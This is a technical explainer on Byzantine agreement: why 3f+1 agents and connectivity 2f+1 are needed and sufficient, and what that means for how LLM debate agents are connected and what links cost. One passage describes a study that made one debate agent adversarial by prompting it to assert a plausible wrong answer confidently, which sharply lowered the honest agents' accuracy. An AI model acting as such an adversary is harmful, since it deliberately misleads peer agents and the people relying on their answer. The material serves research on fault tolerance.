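# Byzantine agreement and the communication graphs of LLM agents: how much connectivity is needed to tolerate faulty agents

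## What are Byzantine agreement and an agent communication graph?

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing in which the honest members of a group must agree on one value by exchanging messages, while other members send false or contradictory ones. Nobody knows in advance which members are faulty. Whether the honest members can succeed depends on the size of the group, the number of faulty members, and the communication graph, which shows who can send messages directly to whom. Researchers first worked on the problem in the late 1970s for aircraft computers. It now also arises in systems where several large language models (LLMs) read each other's answers to a question before the group commits to one. Any of those models can be wrong or controlled by an attacker, and every message a model reads costs money.

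### Aircraft computers and generals

When it became clear that computers would fly commercial aircraft, NASA funded research into making them reliable enough. *SIFT*, by Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues, describes one such project at the research institute SRI, in which several general-purpose computers do the same work and exchange results so that the aircraft survives if some of them fail. These computers constantly have to agree on small things, such as the time or a sensor reading. If they all work, they can agree easily by exchanging their values and taking an average.

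Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed how a single faulty machine can prevent the others from agreeing. Suppose three machines average their readings, where A reads 10, B reads 12 and C is faulty. If C stays silent, A and B both compute 11. If C sends 20 to both, they both compute 14, which is inaccurate, but they still agree. But if C sends 8 to A and 20 to B, A computes 10 and B computes 14, so the two working machines act on different values. Sending conflicting messages to different recipients in the same round is called equivocation.

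A crash can also leave A and B with different information, if C fails after writing to A but before writing to B. A can fix this by forwarding C's message, which B can believe because a machine that only crashes never sends anything false. Forwarding doesn't resolve an equivocation. If A reports that C sent 8 but B received 20, B can't tell whether C sent two different numbers or A is misreporting. Pease and colleagues showed that the group needs more than three times as many machines as faults if faulty machines can falsify what they relay, but any number of machines is enough if they can only withhold it.

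A fault can give processors conflicting values without malice. For example, a failing sensor can put a marginal voltage on a shared wire, which one processor reads as 0 and another as 1.

That last example comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which retold the problem as a story and gave it its name. Divisions of the Byzantine army camp around an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must all adopt the same plan, attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors. In a note on the paper, Lamport explained that he used a story because he thought a puzzle about philosophers at a dinner table had drawn more attention than it deserved by being one. The generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania. In a note on the work of Pease and colleagues, Lamport recalled that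 before 1980 people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. Shostak found a solution for four processors and proved that fewer are not enough in general. Pease extended the solution to any number of faults.

### What the honest agents have to achieve

The participants are n agents. Up to f of them may be Byzantine, which means they may send anything, including nothing. The number f is the most faults the system must survive, not the number that actually occur. Honest agents follow the protocol, but they do not know which of the others are faulty.

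Each agent starts with an input and has to produce an output. Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, state the goal as follows, with "non-faulty" where "honest" stands here:

- Agreement: all honest agents output the same value.
- Validity: the output of each honest agent is the input of some honest agent.
- Termination: every honest agent produces its output in finite time.

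Dropping any one of these conditions makes the problem trivial, because a useless procedure can then satisfy the others. Without validity, all agents could always output 0, and without agreement, each agent could output its own input.

A weaker and very common form of validity requires only that if all honest agents start with the same value, they output that value. With yes-or-no inputs the two forms are equivalent, because when honest agents disagree, each possible output is already some honest agent's input. With more than two possible answers, the forms differ. If some honest agents start with B on a multiple-choice question and the rest start with C, the weaker form allows them all to output D, though none of them started with D. Neither form requires the output to be correct. If every honest agent starts with the same wrong answer, both forms require them to output it.

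The early papers set up the problem slightly differently. Pease and colleagues wanted every honest machine to compute the same list of n values, one per machine, with correct entries for all the honest ones. Lamport and colleagues broke that task into n smaller ones. In each, one general acts as commander and sends an order to the rest. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Both versions lead to agreement, because honest agents that apply the same rule, such as a majority vote, to identical lists get the same result. A majority vote also gives the weaker form of validity when n is more than 3f, because the honest agents' values then fill more than two-thirds of the list, so a value they all share wins.

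These definitions usually assume a synchronous system, which runs in rounds. In each round, every agent sends its messages, receives what its neighbours sent in that round, and then computes what to send next. Lamport and colleagues required that every message arrive intact, that the receiver know who sent it, and that the receiver be able to detect a missing message. The last requirement depends on the rounds, because without a time limit the receiver couldn't tell a traitor who sent nothing from a messenger who was slow. If a round ends and an expected message hasn't arrived, the receiver uses a default such as "retreat".

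### Links, cuts and connectivity

Pease and colleagues assumed that every machine could send messages directly to every other. Lamport and colleagues also considered the case where physical barriers prevent some generals from doing this. They treated the generals as the nodes of a graph, with a link between any two who can message each other directly. In a graph of agents, two agents with a link are neighbours, and an agent's degree is how many neighbours it has. Agents without a link depend on others to relay their messages.

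The shape of the graph matters when agents have to relay messages. Lamport and colleagues observed that if every message from a loyal commander to some lieutenant has to pass through traitors, nothing can guarantee that the order arrives. A cut is a set of agents whose removal splits the graph into separate pieces, and the graph's vertex connectivity is the size of its smallest cut. A complete graph, where every agent is a neighbour of every other, has no cut, so its connectivity is n − 1 by convention.

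Menger's theorem (1927) states that a graph has connectivity at least k exactly when any two of its agents have k paths between them that share no intermediate agent. An agent can therefore send k copies of a message along separate paths. Each faulty relay is on at most one of these paths, so f faulty relays can spoil at most f copies. If more than half the copies are guaranteed to arrive intact, the receiver can accept the majority version.

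Here is how the standard shapes compare on six agents.

| Shape | Links | Smallest degree | A smallest cut | Vertex connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | any one of the four inner agents | 1 |
| Star | 5 | 1 | the hub | 1 |
| Tree (root, two children, three grandchildren) | 5 | 1 | the root, or any other agent with two or more neighbours | 1 |
| Cycle | 6 | 2 | any two agents that are not neighbours | 2 |
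| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | none | 5 |

The chain and the star are trees, so there is exactly one path between any two agents, and each agent between them on that path is a cut by itself. Adding one link between the ends of the chain turns it into a cycle and gives each pair of agents a second path. Removing any one agent from the cycle leaves a connected chain of five, but removing two that are not neighbours splits it into two pieces. In the complete graph, any two agents have their direct link plus one path through each of the four others, which gives the five paths required by Menger's theorem.

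Connectivity cannot exceed the smallest degree, because removing all of an agent's neighbours cuts that agent off. A graph of n agents with connectivity k therefore has at least nk/2 links. Six agents need at least nine links for connectivity 3, and dividing them into two teams of three and linking each agent to everyone on the other team achieves this with exactly nine. Having many links does not guarantee high connectivity. Two complete groups of six that share one member contain 30 links among eleven agents, and every agent has at least five neighbours, but the connectivity is only 1 because all traffic between the groups passes through the shared member.

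### LLM agents as nodes

An LLM agent is a running instance of a language model with its own prompt, the text it reads before it writes. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an arrangement that many later systems copy. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This step can repeat for several rounds. In the version that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, the program returns the majority answer from the last round.

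This procedure resembles a synchronous protocol. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), for example, each round starts only after every agent has finished the previous one. However, no rule forces the agents to agree. Du and colleagues found that their agents nearly always converged on one answer, which they tentatively attributed to training that makes models agreeable. They also noted that nothing guarantees convergence. The closing vote produces a single answer whether or not the agents agree, but it relies on a counting program outside the group, which must itself be trustworthy.

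The communication graph records which answers the program pastes into which prompts. Du and colleagues used the complete graph, mostly with three agents. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five arrangements: no communication, a sequence, a hub with spokes, a tree and a full mesh. In the hub and the tree, answers travel only one way, from the workers to the hub and from each pair of children to their parent. The connectivity values in the table assume that messages can travel both ways along a link, so they are upper limits for one-way designs like these.

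Agents in such a system go wrong in different ways. A mistaken agent follows the protocol but sends a wrong answer. Du and colleagues give an example in which two agents count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other set up the wrong equation, resorted to trial and error, and answered 225. After reading both solutions, it accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 only after another round.

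An adversarial agent works for an attacker, by design or because someone has manipulated it. Nilayam and colleagues made one agent in a group of three adversarial using only its prompt. They changed the correct answer slightly to get a plausible wrong one, then told the agent to commit to it and argue for it briefly, without checking or hedging. The two honest agents were copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on hard mathematics problems, and the third agent was a different model. The honest agents ended at 22% accuracy when the third agent was adversarial and 71% when the same model was honest. With a third copy of Llama instead, accuracy was 42%, so part of that gap comes from losing the outside model's help. The fall from 42% to 22% is the better measure of the harm. The adversary caused it without equivocating, since both honest agents read the same wrong answer.

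### What a link costs

When one LLM agent reads another's message, that message becomes part of its prompt, and providers charge for prompts by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) counts n(n − 1) messages per round in a complete graph of n agents. A sparse graph in which each agent reads at most k others needs at most nk. With eight agents, the complete graph takes 56 messages per round, while a sparse graph in which each agent reads two others takes 16.

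Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) show in *Think More or Read More?* that an agent in a complete graph of n agents reads q + (n − 1)m tokens per round, where q is the length of the question and m the length of each message. If the question takes 200 tokens and each message 300, one of eight agents reads 2,300 tokens a round when it reads all the others and 800 when it reads two. When reading and reasoning share a fixed token budget, the extra reading leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. In 980 comparisons under such a budget, a majority vote without any messages matched or beat debate 93% of the time. The five models were small (3 to 12 billion parameters), and the gap nearly vanished when the budget was generous, so the result tells us more about tight budgets than about debate in general. With a generous budget, an extra link still adds cost and delay but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

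*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse communication graphs with eight agents. In a ring, each agent read the same two neighbours in every round, and the group took a majority vote at the end. Fourteen rounds on GPT-4o-mini used about 57,000 tokens per question. When each agent instead read two randomly chosen peers and the group stopped after three rounds, it used about 12,000 tokens per question with no loss of average accuracy.

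Wang and colleagues included no adversary among the eight agents, so these figures measure the savings from sparse reading but not its effect on fault tolerance. By the classical theorem on Byzantine agreement, tolerating f faulty agents among n requires n to be more than 3f and the graph's connectivity to be more than 2f. Eight agents are more than enough to tolerate one fault, but a ring has connectivity 2 and the theorem requires 3. Reaching connectivity 3 with eight agents takes at least 12 links, compared with 8 in the ring and 28 in the complete graph. Since links use tokens, how few are enough for the honest agents to agree on one answer when some of the others are faulty?

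## Why are 3f+1 agents and connectivity 2f+1 both needed, and why are they enough?

In a graph where every link carries messages both ways, honest agents can reach Byzantine agreement despite f faulty ones if and only if there are at least 3f+1 agents in total and the graph's vertex connectivity is at least 2f+1. Dolev (1981) proved this in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, and the theorem was published in a journal a year later in Dolev (1982), *The Byzantine generals strike again*.

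To tolerate f faults, a graph needs n ≥ 3f + 1 agents and connectivity k ≥ 2f + 1. The most faults it can tolerate is therefore the smaller of (n − 1)/3 and (k − 1)/2, each rounded down.

| Graph | n | k | Limit from n | Limit from k | Faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star of eight | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of eight | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two teams of three, each agent linked to the whole other team | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
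| Complete graph of six | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Complete graph of seven | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A ring of a hundred agents tolerates no faults because its connectivity is only 2, and tolerating one fault requires 3. A complete graph of six agents has connectivity 5, which is enough for two faults, but tolerating two faults also requires seven agents. For a single fault, checking connectivity is enough, since any graph with connectivity 3 has at least four agents. For f ≥ 2, both conditions must be checked.

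Lamport and colleagues had already found a protocol for some incomplete graphs, but it required every agent to have 3f neighbours with separate routes to everyone else. With seven agents and two faults, only the complete graph meets that requirement. Dolev's condition requires only connectivity 5, so the graph can lose three of its 21 links, provided no two of them share an agent.

The theorem assumes that agents communicate in synchronous rounds and that every agent knows the list of members and the value of f. An agent can tell which neighbour sent it a message, but it can't check who wrote a message that the neighbour passed on.

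The agents need an agreed limit f because evidence alone may never identify which of them are faulty. Dolev describes a processor that receives one value from a processor z, and then hears from all the others that z sent them a different value. z appears faulty, but z and the first processor could be the only reliable ones, with all the others sending false reports. Only a limit on the number of faults can rule this out.

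### Three agents and one fault

Suppose three agents, a, b and c, are all linked to each other. If c contradicts what a told b, then b can't tell whether a or c is faulty, just as with the three machines averaging their readings. As Roughgarden explains in *Foundations of Blockchains* (2021), a could have told b and c different things, or c could be misreporting what a said.

That is the right intuition, but it isn't yet a proof. Lamport and colleagues gave a similar argument and then told readers to be very suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of messages, and a protocol with many more rounds might let agents cross-check what everyone said. A proof has to rule out every possible protocol.

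Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems*, found a short way to do this. They suppose that a working protocol exists, and then run it in a setting it was not designed for. The proof uses two axioms:

- Locality: an agent's behaviour depends only on its program, its own input and the messages that reach it. If two situations give it the same input and the same messages, it produces the same output in both.
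- Fault: a faulty agent can send on each link whatever an honest agent would have sent there in some other run, and it can imitate a different run on each link.

Unforgeable signatures and local broadcast each remove some of the power that the fault axiom assumes faulty agents have, so the proof doesn't cover systems with either one.

We can install the supposed protocol on six machines instead of three and connect them in a ring in the order a, b, c, a′, b′, c′. Machines a, b and c get input 0, and machines a′, b′ and c′ get input 1. The program on c is written for one neighbour of type a and one of type b, and its neighbours here are a′ and b. Every other machine also has neighbours of the right types, so each can run its program with no local sign that it is not in the triangle. The protocol is not guaranteed to reach agreement on a ring of six, or even to stop, but the machines will do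 something, and what they do follows from how the protocol must behave in the triangle.

Agents b and c both have input 0. In the ring, b receives messages from a, and c receives messages from a′. In the triangle, a faulty agent a could send b and c the same messages by imitating a towards b and a′ towards c. Validity requires b and c to output 0 in that triangle, because they are honest and both have input 0. By locality, they also output 0 in the ring.

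Machines a′ and b′ both have input 1. What they receive matches a triangle in which c is faulty, so they output 1.

That leaves c and a′, which are neighbours in the ring. They receive the same messages as they would in a triangle where b is faulty and acts like the ring's b towards c and like b′ towards a′. Their inputs differ, so validity doesn't constrain their outputs, but agreement requires the outputs to be the same. Yet c outputs 0 and a′ outputs 1, so the supposed protocol can't exist.

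The faulty agent needs no special knowledge for these imitations. Roughgarden points out that it can simulate the four missing machines by running the protocol's own code, then pass on the messages that come out at each end of the simulated chain.

The impossibility result extends to any group with n between 3 and 3f. We can split the agents into three teams of at most f and have each corner of the triangle run one team. If a protocol for n agents could survive f faults, this arrangement would survive one faulty corner, which the triangle proof rules out. Lamport and colleagues presented this step as a story in which three Byzantine generals each simulate a third of a larger Albanian army. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) gives a separate argument for two agents. Each agent must output its own input in case the other is faulty, so two honest agents with different inputs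 disagree.

Making random choices doesn't let three agents reliably tolerate a fault either. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) shows that when a commander sends a bit to two others and one of the three is faulty, the best guaranteed chance of success is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%.

In their protocol, one lieutenant keeps the bit it received with probability 0.618, otherwise flips it, and then tells the second lieutenant its choice. If that choice differs from the bit the second received from the commander, the second keeps its own bit with probability 0.618. When a faulty commander sends them different bits, they disagree only if both keep their bits, which happens about 38% of the time.

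The 62% figure assumes that the faulty processor can see the honest processors' messages in each round before it sends its own. If it has to send at the same time as the others, the limit rises to two-thirds, which is still well short of a guarantee. Graham and Yao credit the two-thirds result to Karlin and Yao.

### Four agents in a ring

Four agents can tolerate one fault in a complete graph, but not in a ring a, b, c, d. In the ring, agents a and c have no direct link, so every message between them goes through b or d. If b and d deliver different versions of a message, the receiver can't tell which is correct.

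Even announcing that the faulty agent is either b or d would not help. Dolev noted that the faulty agent can act as a "filter", so that the two agents it separates always see different values and never learn which relay to distrust.

The proof follows the same plan as for the triangle. We take two copies of the ring, a, b, c, d with input 0 and a′, b′, c′, d′ with input 1. We remove the link between a and d and the link between a′ and d′, then connect a to d′ and a′ to d. This produces one ring of eight machines in the order a, b, c, d, a′, b′, c′, d′. It is a double cover of the original ring, meaning that each agent appears twice and each copy is linked to copies of that agent's original neighbours.

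MIT OpenCourseWare works through three overlapping groups of machines in this larger ring.

| Machines | Inputs | Ring of four that looks identical to them | What they must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0, 0, 0 | d is faulty and imitates d′ towards a and d towards c | 0, by validity |
| a′, b′, c′ | 1, 1, 1 | d is faulty and imitates d towards a′ and d′ towards c′ | 1, by validity |
| c′, d′, a | 1, 1, 0 | b is faulty and imitates b′ towards c′ and b towards a | the same value, by agreement |

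Machine a must output 0 in the top row and machine c′ must output 1 in the middle row, but the bottom row requires their outputs to match. So no protocol for the ring of four can tolerate one faulty agent, even though four agents would be enough if every pair had a direct link.

### Any cut of 2f agents

Now suppose a cut of at most 2f agents disconnects the graph. We can divide the cut into two sets, B and D, with at most f agents in each. Let A be the agents in one of the pieces left after removing the cut, and let C be the agents in all the others. There are no links between A and C.

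The proof uses two copies of the whole graph, one with input 0 and one with input 1. Each link between an agent in A and an agent in D is rerouted to connect one copy to the other. All other links stay within their own copy, including any between B and D. The table for the ring of four then applies, with groups in place of single agents. Each row requires only B or only D to be faulty, which is at most f agents, and the same contradiction follows.

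(A complete graph has no cut, but if its connectivity is 2f or less then it has at most 2f + 1 agents. That is too few to tolerate f faults by the triangle argument.)

Suppose f = 2, and an agent in C needs to know which answer an agent in A gave. Four relays separate the two sides. Two report that the answer was "B", and the other two report that it was "C". The receiver knows that at most two relays are faulty, but either pair could be the faulty one. With a fifth relay, the receiver could believe the majority, because at least three relays would be honest and at most two could report a false answer.

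In every row of the table, the faulty agents are in the cut, so the proof does not rule out protocols that cope well with faults elsewhere in a poorly connected graph. For example, the two complete groups of six that share one member can communicate reliably if that member is honest. But a system that tolerates one fault has to work whichever agent fails, including the shared one.

Randomisation doesn't lower the connectivity requirement. Wang and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks*, studied systems in which messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Deterministic protocols can't guarantee agreement in such systems with even one fault, on any graph. Wang and Wattenhofer gave a randomised protocol that succeeds with high probability when the connectivity is at least 2f + 1 and fewer than a third of the agents are faulty, and proved that no randomised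 protocol works with lower connectivity.

### Getting a message past faulty relays

To show that the two conditions are enough, Dolev first showed how an honest agent can send a value to another honest agent when the two may not be directly linked. If the graph has connectivity 2f + 1, Menger's theorem guarantees 2f + 1 paths between them that share no relay. The sender sends a copy along each path, so at least f + 1 copies arrive unaltered and at most f can be false.

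The receiver still has to know which path each copy took. Otherwise one faulty relay could send many forged copies and outvote the genuine ones. In Dolev's solution, each agent records the name of the neighbour that handed it the message. Relays aren't trusted to add their own names, because a faulty one could leave its name off or invent a route. A faulty relay can still alter everything written before the message reached it, but it can't stop the next honest agent from recording the faulty relay's name.

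The full procedure, when everyone knows the graph and has planned the routes in advance, goes as follows:

1. The sender sends a copy of its value along each of 2f + 1 planned paths that share no relay.
2. Each agent that receives a copy appends the name of the neighbour it came from and, if it is a relay, forwards the copy to the next agent on the path.
3. The receiver throws away any copy whose recorded route differs from the planned one.
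4. If f + 1 of the remaining copies carry the same value, the receiver accepts it. Otherwise it records that it received no valid value.

In the example with two teams of three, agents 1, 2 and 3 are on one team and 4, 5 and 6 are on the other. Agent 1 needs to send its answer, "B", to its teammate, agent 2. They have no direct link, so agent 1 sends copies through 4, 5 and 6. Suppose agent 5 is faulty and changes its copy to "D". Agent 2 receives "B" from 4 and 6 and "D" from 5, and accepts "B" because f + 1 = 2 copies carry it. Agent 5 could also send a second forged copy, labelled as having come through agent 4. Agent 2 adds the sender, 5, to the end of that label, sees that the route 1, 4, 5 matches none of the planned routes, and discards the copy.

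If agent 1 sent nothing, agent 5 couldn't get agent 2 to accept a fake message, because agent 5 can supply only one copy with a valid route and agent 2 needs two. Relaying therefore protects against invented messages as well as altered ones.

A group can imitate a complete graph by running this relay procedure whenever a complete-graph protocol tells one agent to message another. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Consensus*, a textbook chapter, proves that this works for any complete-graph protocol on any graph with connectivity 2f + 1. It also shows that each round of the original protocol takes at most n rounds of relaying, since no path is longer than that. Messages can grow by a factor of roughly n², because a single agent may be relaying for nearly every pair.

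Many graphs do far better than these limits. In the two teams of three, agents on opposite teams have a direct link and teammates are two steps apart, so simulating each round of the complete-graph protocol takes only two rounds.

### When nobody knows the graph

Planned routes require everyone to know who has a link to whom. Dolev also considered networks in which agents know the names of all the members but only their own links. These agents need no more connectivity than agents who know the whole graph, a finding Dolev called surprising. The same threshold therefore holds for every level of knowledge in between.

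Without planned routes, the sender sends its value to all its neighbours, which flood it through the graph. Each agent that receives a copy checks the route recorded with it. If the route contains a name the agent doesn't recognise, or the same name twice, the agent ignores the copy. Otherwise it appends the name of the neighbour that delivered the copy and forwards it to every neighbour not already on the route. This check also ensures that the flooding eventually stops.

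The receiver then looks for f + 1 copies that carry the same value and have no relay in common. Dolev calls such copies independent. Any copy that has passed through faulty agents carries the name of at least the last faulty agent that handled it. If f + 1 independent copies were all false, they would carry the names of f + 1 different faulty agents, but there are only f.

A receiver learns very little from the number of copies alone. When agent 1 floods a message to agent 2 in the two teams of three, nine copies arrive. Three pass through a single member of the other team, and six pass through one member of the other team, then agent 3, then another member. Agent 5 is on five of the nine routes, so if it is faulty, it can falsify five copies and make a majority vote give the wrong value. But all five false copies list agent 5 on their routes, so no two of them are independent. The copy relayed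 only by agent 4 and the copy relayed only by agent 6 are independent, and agent 2 accepts their value.

Flooding can take on the order of n! messages in the worst case, according to *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024), where n! is the number of ways to arrange n agents in a line. The receiver also needs a lot of computation to find independent copies among so many messages. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks (Extended version)* (2021) calls the method impractical in large networks for both reasons, although later researchers have made it more efficient. Dolev's theorem still holds, because it doesn't limit the number of messages.

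The theorem assumes that the links don't change. Suppose agents a and r have a link only in round 1, and r and b have one only in round 2. Then a can get a message to b through r, but b can't reply. *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2025) studies graphs like this, where the links in a route have to appear in the right order. Reliable communication then depends on how many agents must be removed to break every correctly timed route from sender to receiver.

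Checking this directly is an NP-complete problem, so no one knows an efficient method that works for every changing graph. Bonomi and colleagues identify classes of changing graphs that guarantee reliable communication and are quick to recognise. If LLM agents pick new peers to read in each round, measuring the connectivity of one diagram of all their links could therefore overstate how well they can communicate.

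### From reliable messages to agreement

Relaying ensures that an honest agent's message gets through, but it doesn't stop a faulty agent from sending "B" to one recipient and "C" to another, because the relays will deliver both. This equivocation is also a problem on complete graphs, where solving it requires more than 3f agents.

Lamport and colleagues solved the case of four agents and one fault with two rounds of messages. In the first round, the commander sends its order to the lieutenants, and in the second, each lieutenant tells the others what it received. The group runs this procedure four times in parallel, with each agent as commander once.

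The agents W, X, Y and Z are all directly linked to one another. W and X start with 1, Y starts with 0, and Z is faulty. In the first round, every agent sends its input to the others. Z tells W that its input is 1, but tells X and Y that it is 0.

Suppose the agents stopped here and took a majority vote, using 0 to break ties. W has the values 1, 1, 0 and 1, so it outputs 1. X and Y each have 1, 1, 0 and 0, a tie, so they output 0, and the honest agents fail to agree.

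In the second round they instead report to each other what they heard. This is what the honest agents learn about Z's input:

| Agent | Heard from Z directly | Reports from the other two honest agents | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | X heard 0, Y heard 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | W heard 1, Y heard 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | W heard 1, X heard 0 | 0 |

All three now hold the same collection of reports, one 1 and two 0s, so they assign Z the same value, even though there is no true answer to what Z's input was. If the inputs were answers to a multiple-choice question and Z had sent three different ones, the honest agents would all see the same three-way split and use the same default.

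Z can also give false reports about the others. W's input is 1. X heard this from W directly, and Y confirms it, but Z tells X that W sent 0. X has two reports of 1 and one of 0, so it correctly records 1. Honest agents record every other honest agent's value correctly in the same way, because the direct message and one honest report always outvote Z.

The honest agents therefore finish with identical lists: 1 for W, 1 for X, 0 for Y and 0 for Z. They apply the same majority rule and tie-break, so they all output 0. With only three agents, each would have had one direct message and one report, and could not have told which was right when the two conflicted.

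For larger f, the procedure is recursive. Each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a version of the procedure designed for f − 1 faults, among the remaining lieutenants.

If the commander is faulty, at most f − 1 lieutenants are. Since n is more than 3f, there are more than 3f − 1 lieutenants, which is more than 3(f − 1), so the smaller procedure has enough members to work and gives all honest lieutenants the same reports. If the commander is honest, up to f lieutenants may be faulty, but the honest ones outnumber them at every level, so a majority vote recovers the order.

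The procedure takes f + 1 rounds. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that no deterministic protocol can take fewer in the worst case, even if agents can only crash. The number of messages grows much faster than the number of rounds. One commander's order takes 3 + 6 = 9 messages with four agents and one fault, and 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 with seven agents and two faults.

The chapter from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics describes a protocol called Phase King that needs less communication: agents with yes-or-no inputs send only single bits. It has f + 1 phases of three rounds each, and a different agent serves as king in each phase. All agents start a phase by broadcasting their current opinion. An agent that counts at least n − f votes for its own opinion, including its own vote, broadcasts it again. If at least n − f agents repeat that opinion, the agent keeps it. All other agents adopt whatever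 the king sends.

At least one of the f + 1 kings is honest. An honest king computes its bit from the repeated votes, and this bit always matches the opinion of any honest agent that keeps its own rather than adopting the king's, so all the honest agents hold the same opinion by the end of that phase. Later kings can't undo this, because every honest agent then counts at least n − f votes for the opinion it already holds.

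This protocol also depends on n being more than 3f. Suppose one honest agent counted n − f votes for 0 and another counted n − f votes for 1, for a total of 2n − 2f votes. Honest agents send the same vote to everyone, so only the f faulty agents can appear in both counts, and the total can be at most n + f. When n is more than 3f, 2n − 2f is larger than n + f, so the two counts can't both reach n − f.

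If a graph meets both conditions of Dolev's theorem, relays make it behave like a complete graph, and either protocol can run on top. A faulty agent may serve as a relay for many pairs, but it can disrupt at most one of the 2f + 1 paths between any two agents. With relaying, the two-round procedure for one fault takes four rounds on the two teams of three.

### Having a protocol and running it

Dolev's theorem is about whether some protocol can guarantee agreement. It doesn't predict what a particular group of agents will do.

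When a graph has fewer than 3f+1 agents or connectivity below 2f+1, every protocol has at least one bad run, in which some choice of inputs and some behaviour by at most f faulty agents makes the honest agents break one of the conditions. The theorem does not bound how common such runs are. Eight agents in a ring, one of them faulty, might agree on nearly every question, but no protocol can guarantee it. How much this matters depends partly on where the faults come from, because an attacker can search for bad runs, while random malfunctions cause them only by chance.

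When a graph meets both conditions, the agents still have to run a suitable protocol. The graph of W, X, Y and Z met both conditions from the start, but their one-round vote failed. They reached agreement only after they compared what each had heard.

In the usual form of LLM debate, which Du and colleagues introduced, the agents don't record the routes that claims have taken, check whether a neighbour told everyone the same thing, or wait for f + 1 independent copies before believing a report. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that seven agents debating this way on a graph with connectivity 5 can tolerate even one fault, although a suitable protocol could tolerate two on the same graph.

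## Which assumptions or weaker goals lower the connectivity requirement?

The proof that agreement needs connectivity 2f + 1 assumes that faulty agents can alter any message they relay and send different messages to different neighbours. Signatures prevent the alterations, and local broadcast prevents the conflicting messages, so either one allows agreement on a sparser graph. The proof also assumes that every link works in both directions and that every honest agent has to agree. Changing those assumptions changes which graphs allow agreement.

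### Signed messages

A digital signature is a short piece of data that an agent computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the agent's public key, but producing it requires the secret key. A relay therefore can't change a signed message without the change being detectable.

The impossibility proof for the ring of four fails if agents sign their messages. In one step of that proof, a, b and c are honest with input 0, and the faulty agent d behaves towards a as if c's input were 1. With signatures, d would need a message signed by c stating that c's input is 1. Since c never signed one, d can't imitate this behaviour.

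With signatures, a receiver also needs only one correctly signed copy of a message instead of a majority of matching copies. If the graph has connectivity f + 1, the sender can use f + 1 paths that share no relay, and f faulty relays can block at most f of them, so at least one copy arrives. Since the faulty relays can only block messages, they behave much like machines that crash. Hadzilacos, in *Connectivity requirements for Byzantine Agreement under restricted types of failures*, proved that connectivity above f is necessary and sufficient for deterministic agreement when faulty processors can only stop or omit messages.

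Even signatures and local broadcast together can't lower the required connectivity below f + 1. Suppose f faulty agents form a cut and stay silent, while the honest agents on one side have input 0 and those on the other have input 1. Neither side receives anything from the other, so neither can rule out that every honest agent shares its input. Validity then forces one side to output 0 and the other to output 1, which breaks agreement. Signatures and local broadcast don't prevent this because the faulty agents never forge messages or equivocate.

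Signatures let honest agents prove equivocation. Suppose a faulty commander, Z, signs "B" and sends it to X, then signs "C" and sends it to Y. X and Y forward the messages to each other, and both now hold two conflicting statements that only Z could have signed. They can then treat Z as faulty and use the same default. Three agents can therefore tolerate a faulty commander, which is impossible without signatures.

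With more faults, Z could give a second signed order to a faulty accomplice, which shows it only to X in the last round, when X has no time to pass it on. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) solves this by having every relay add its own signature. An agent accepts a value in round k only if it carries k different signatures, and the protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. A value that X accepts in the last round therefore carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one honest agent has already signed it and sent it to everyone.

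Each agent forwards at most two values, because two are enough to show that the commander is faulty. At the end, an agent that has accepted exactly one value outputs it, and any other agent outputs the default. The protocol takes on the order of n² messages, whereas earlier protocols needed exponentially many. Dolev and Strong also proved that signatures can't reduce the number of rounds below f + 1.

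The results for signed messages assume a complete graph but extend to incomplete ones. If the connectivity is at least f + 1, the honest agents stay connected to each other whichever f agents are faulty, so a signed message reaches all of them if each forwards it to its neighbors.

The number of agents required depends on the form of validity. When one commander sends an order, validity requires nothing if the commander is faulty, and the protocol tolerates any number of faults below n, as the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains. When every agent has its own yes-or-no input and the output must be some honest agent's input, *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) lists n > 2f and connectivity above f as the exact conditions.

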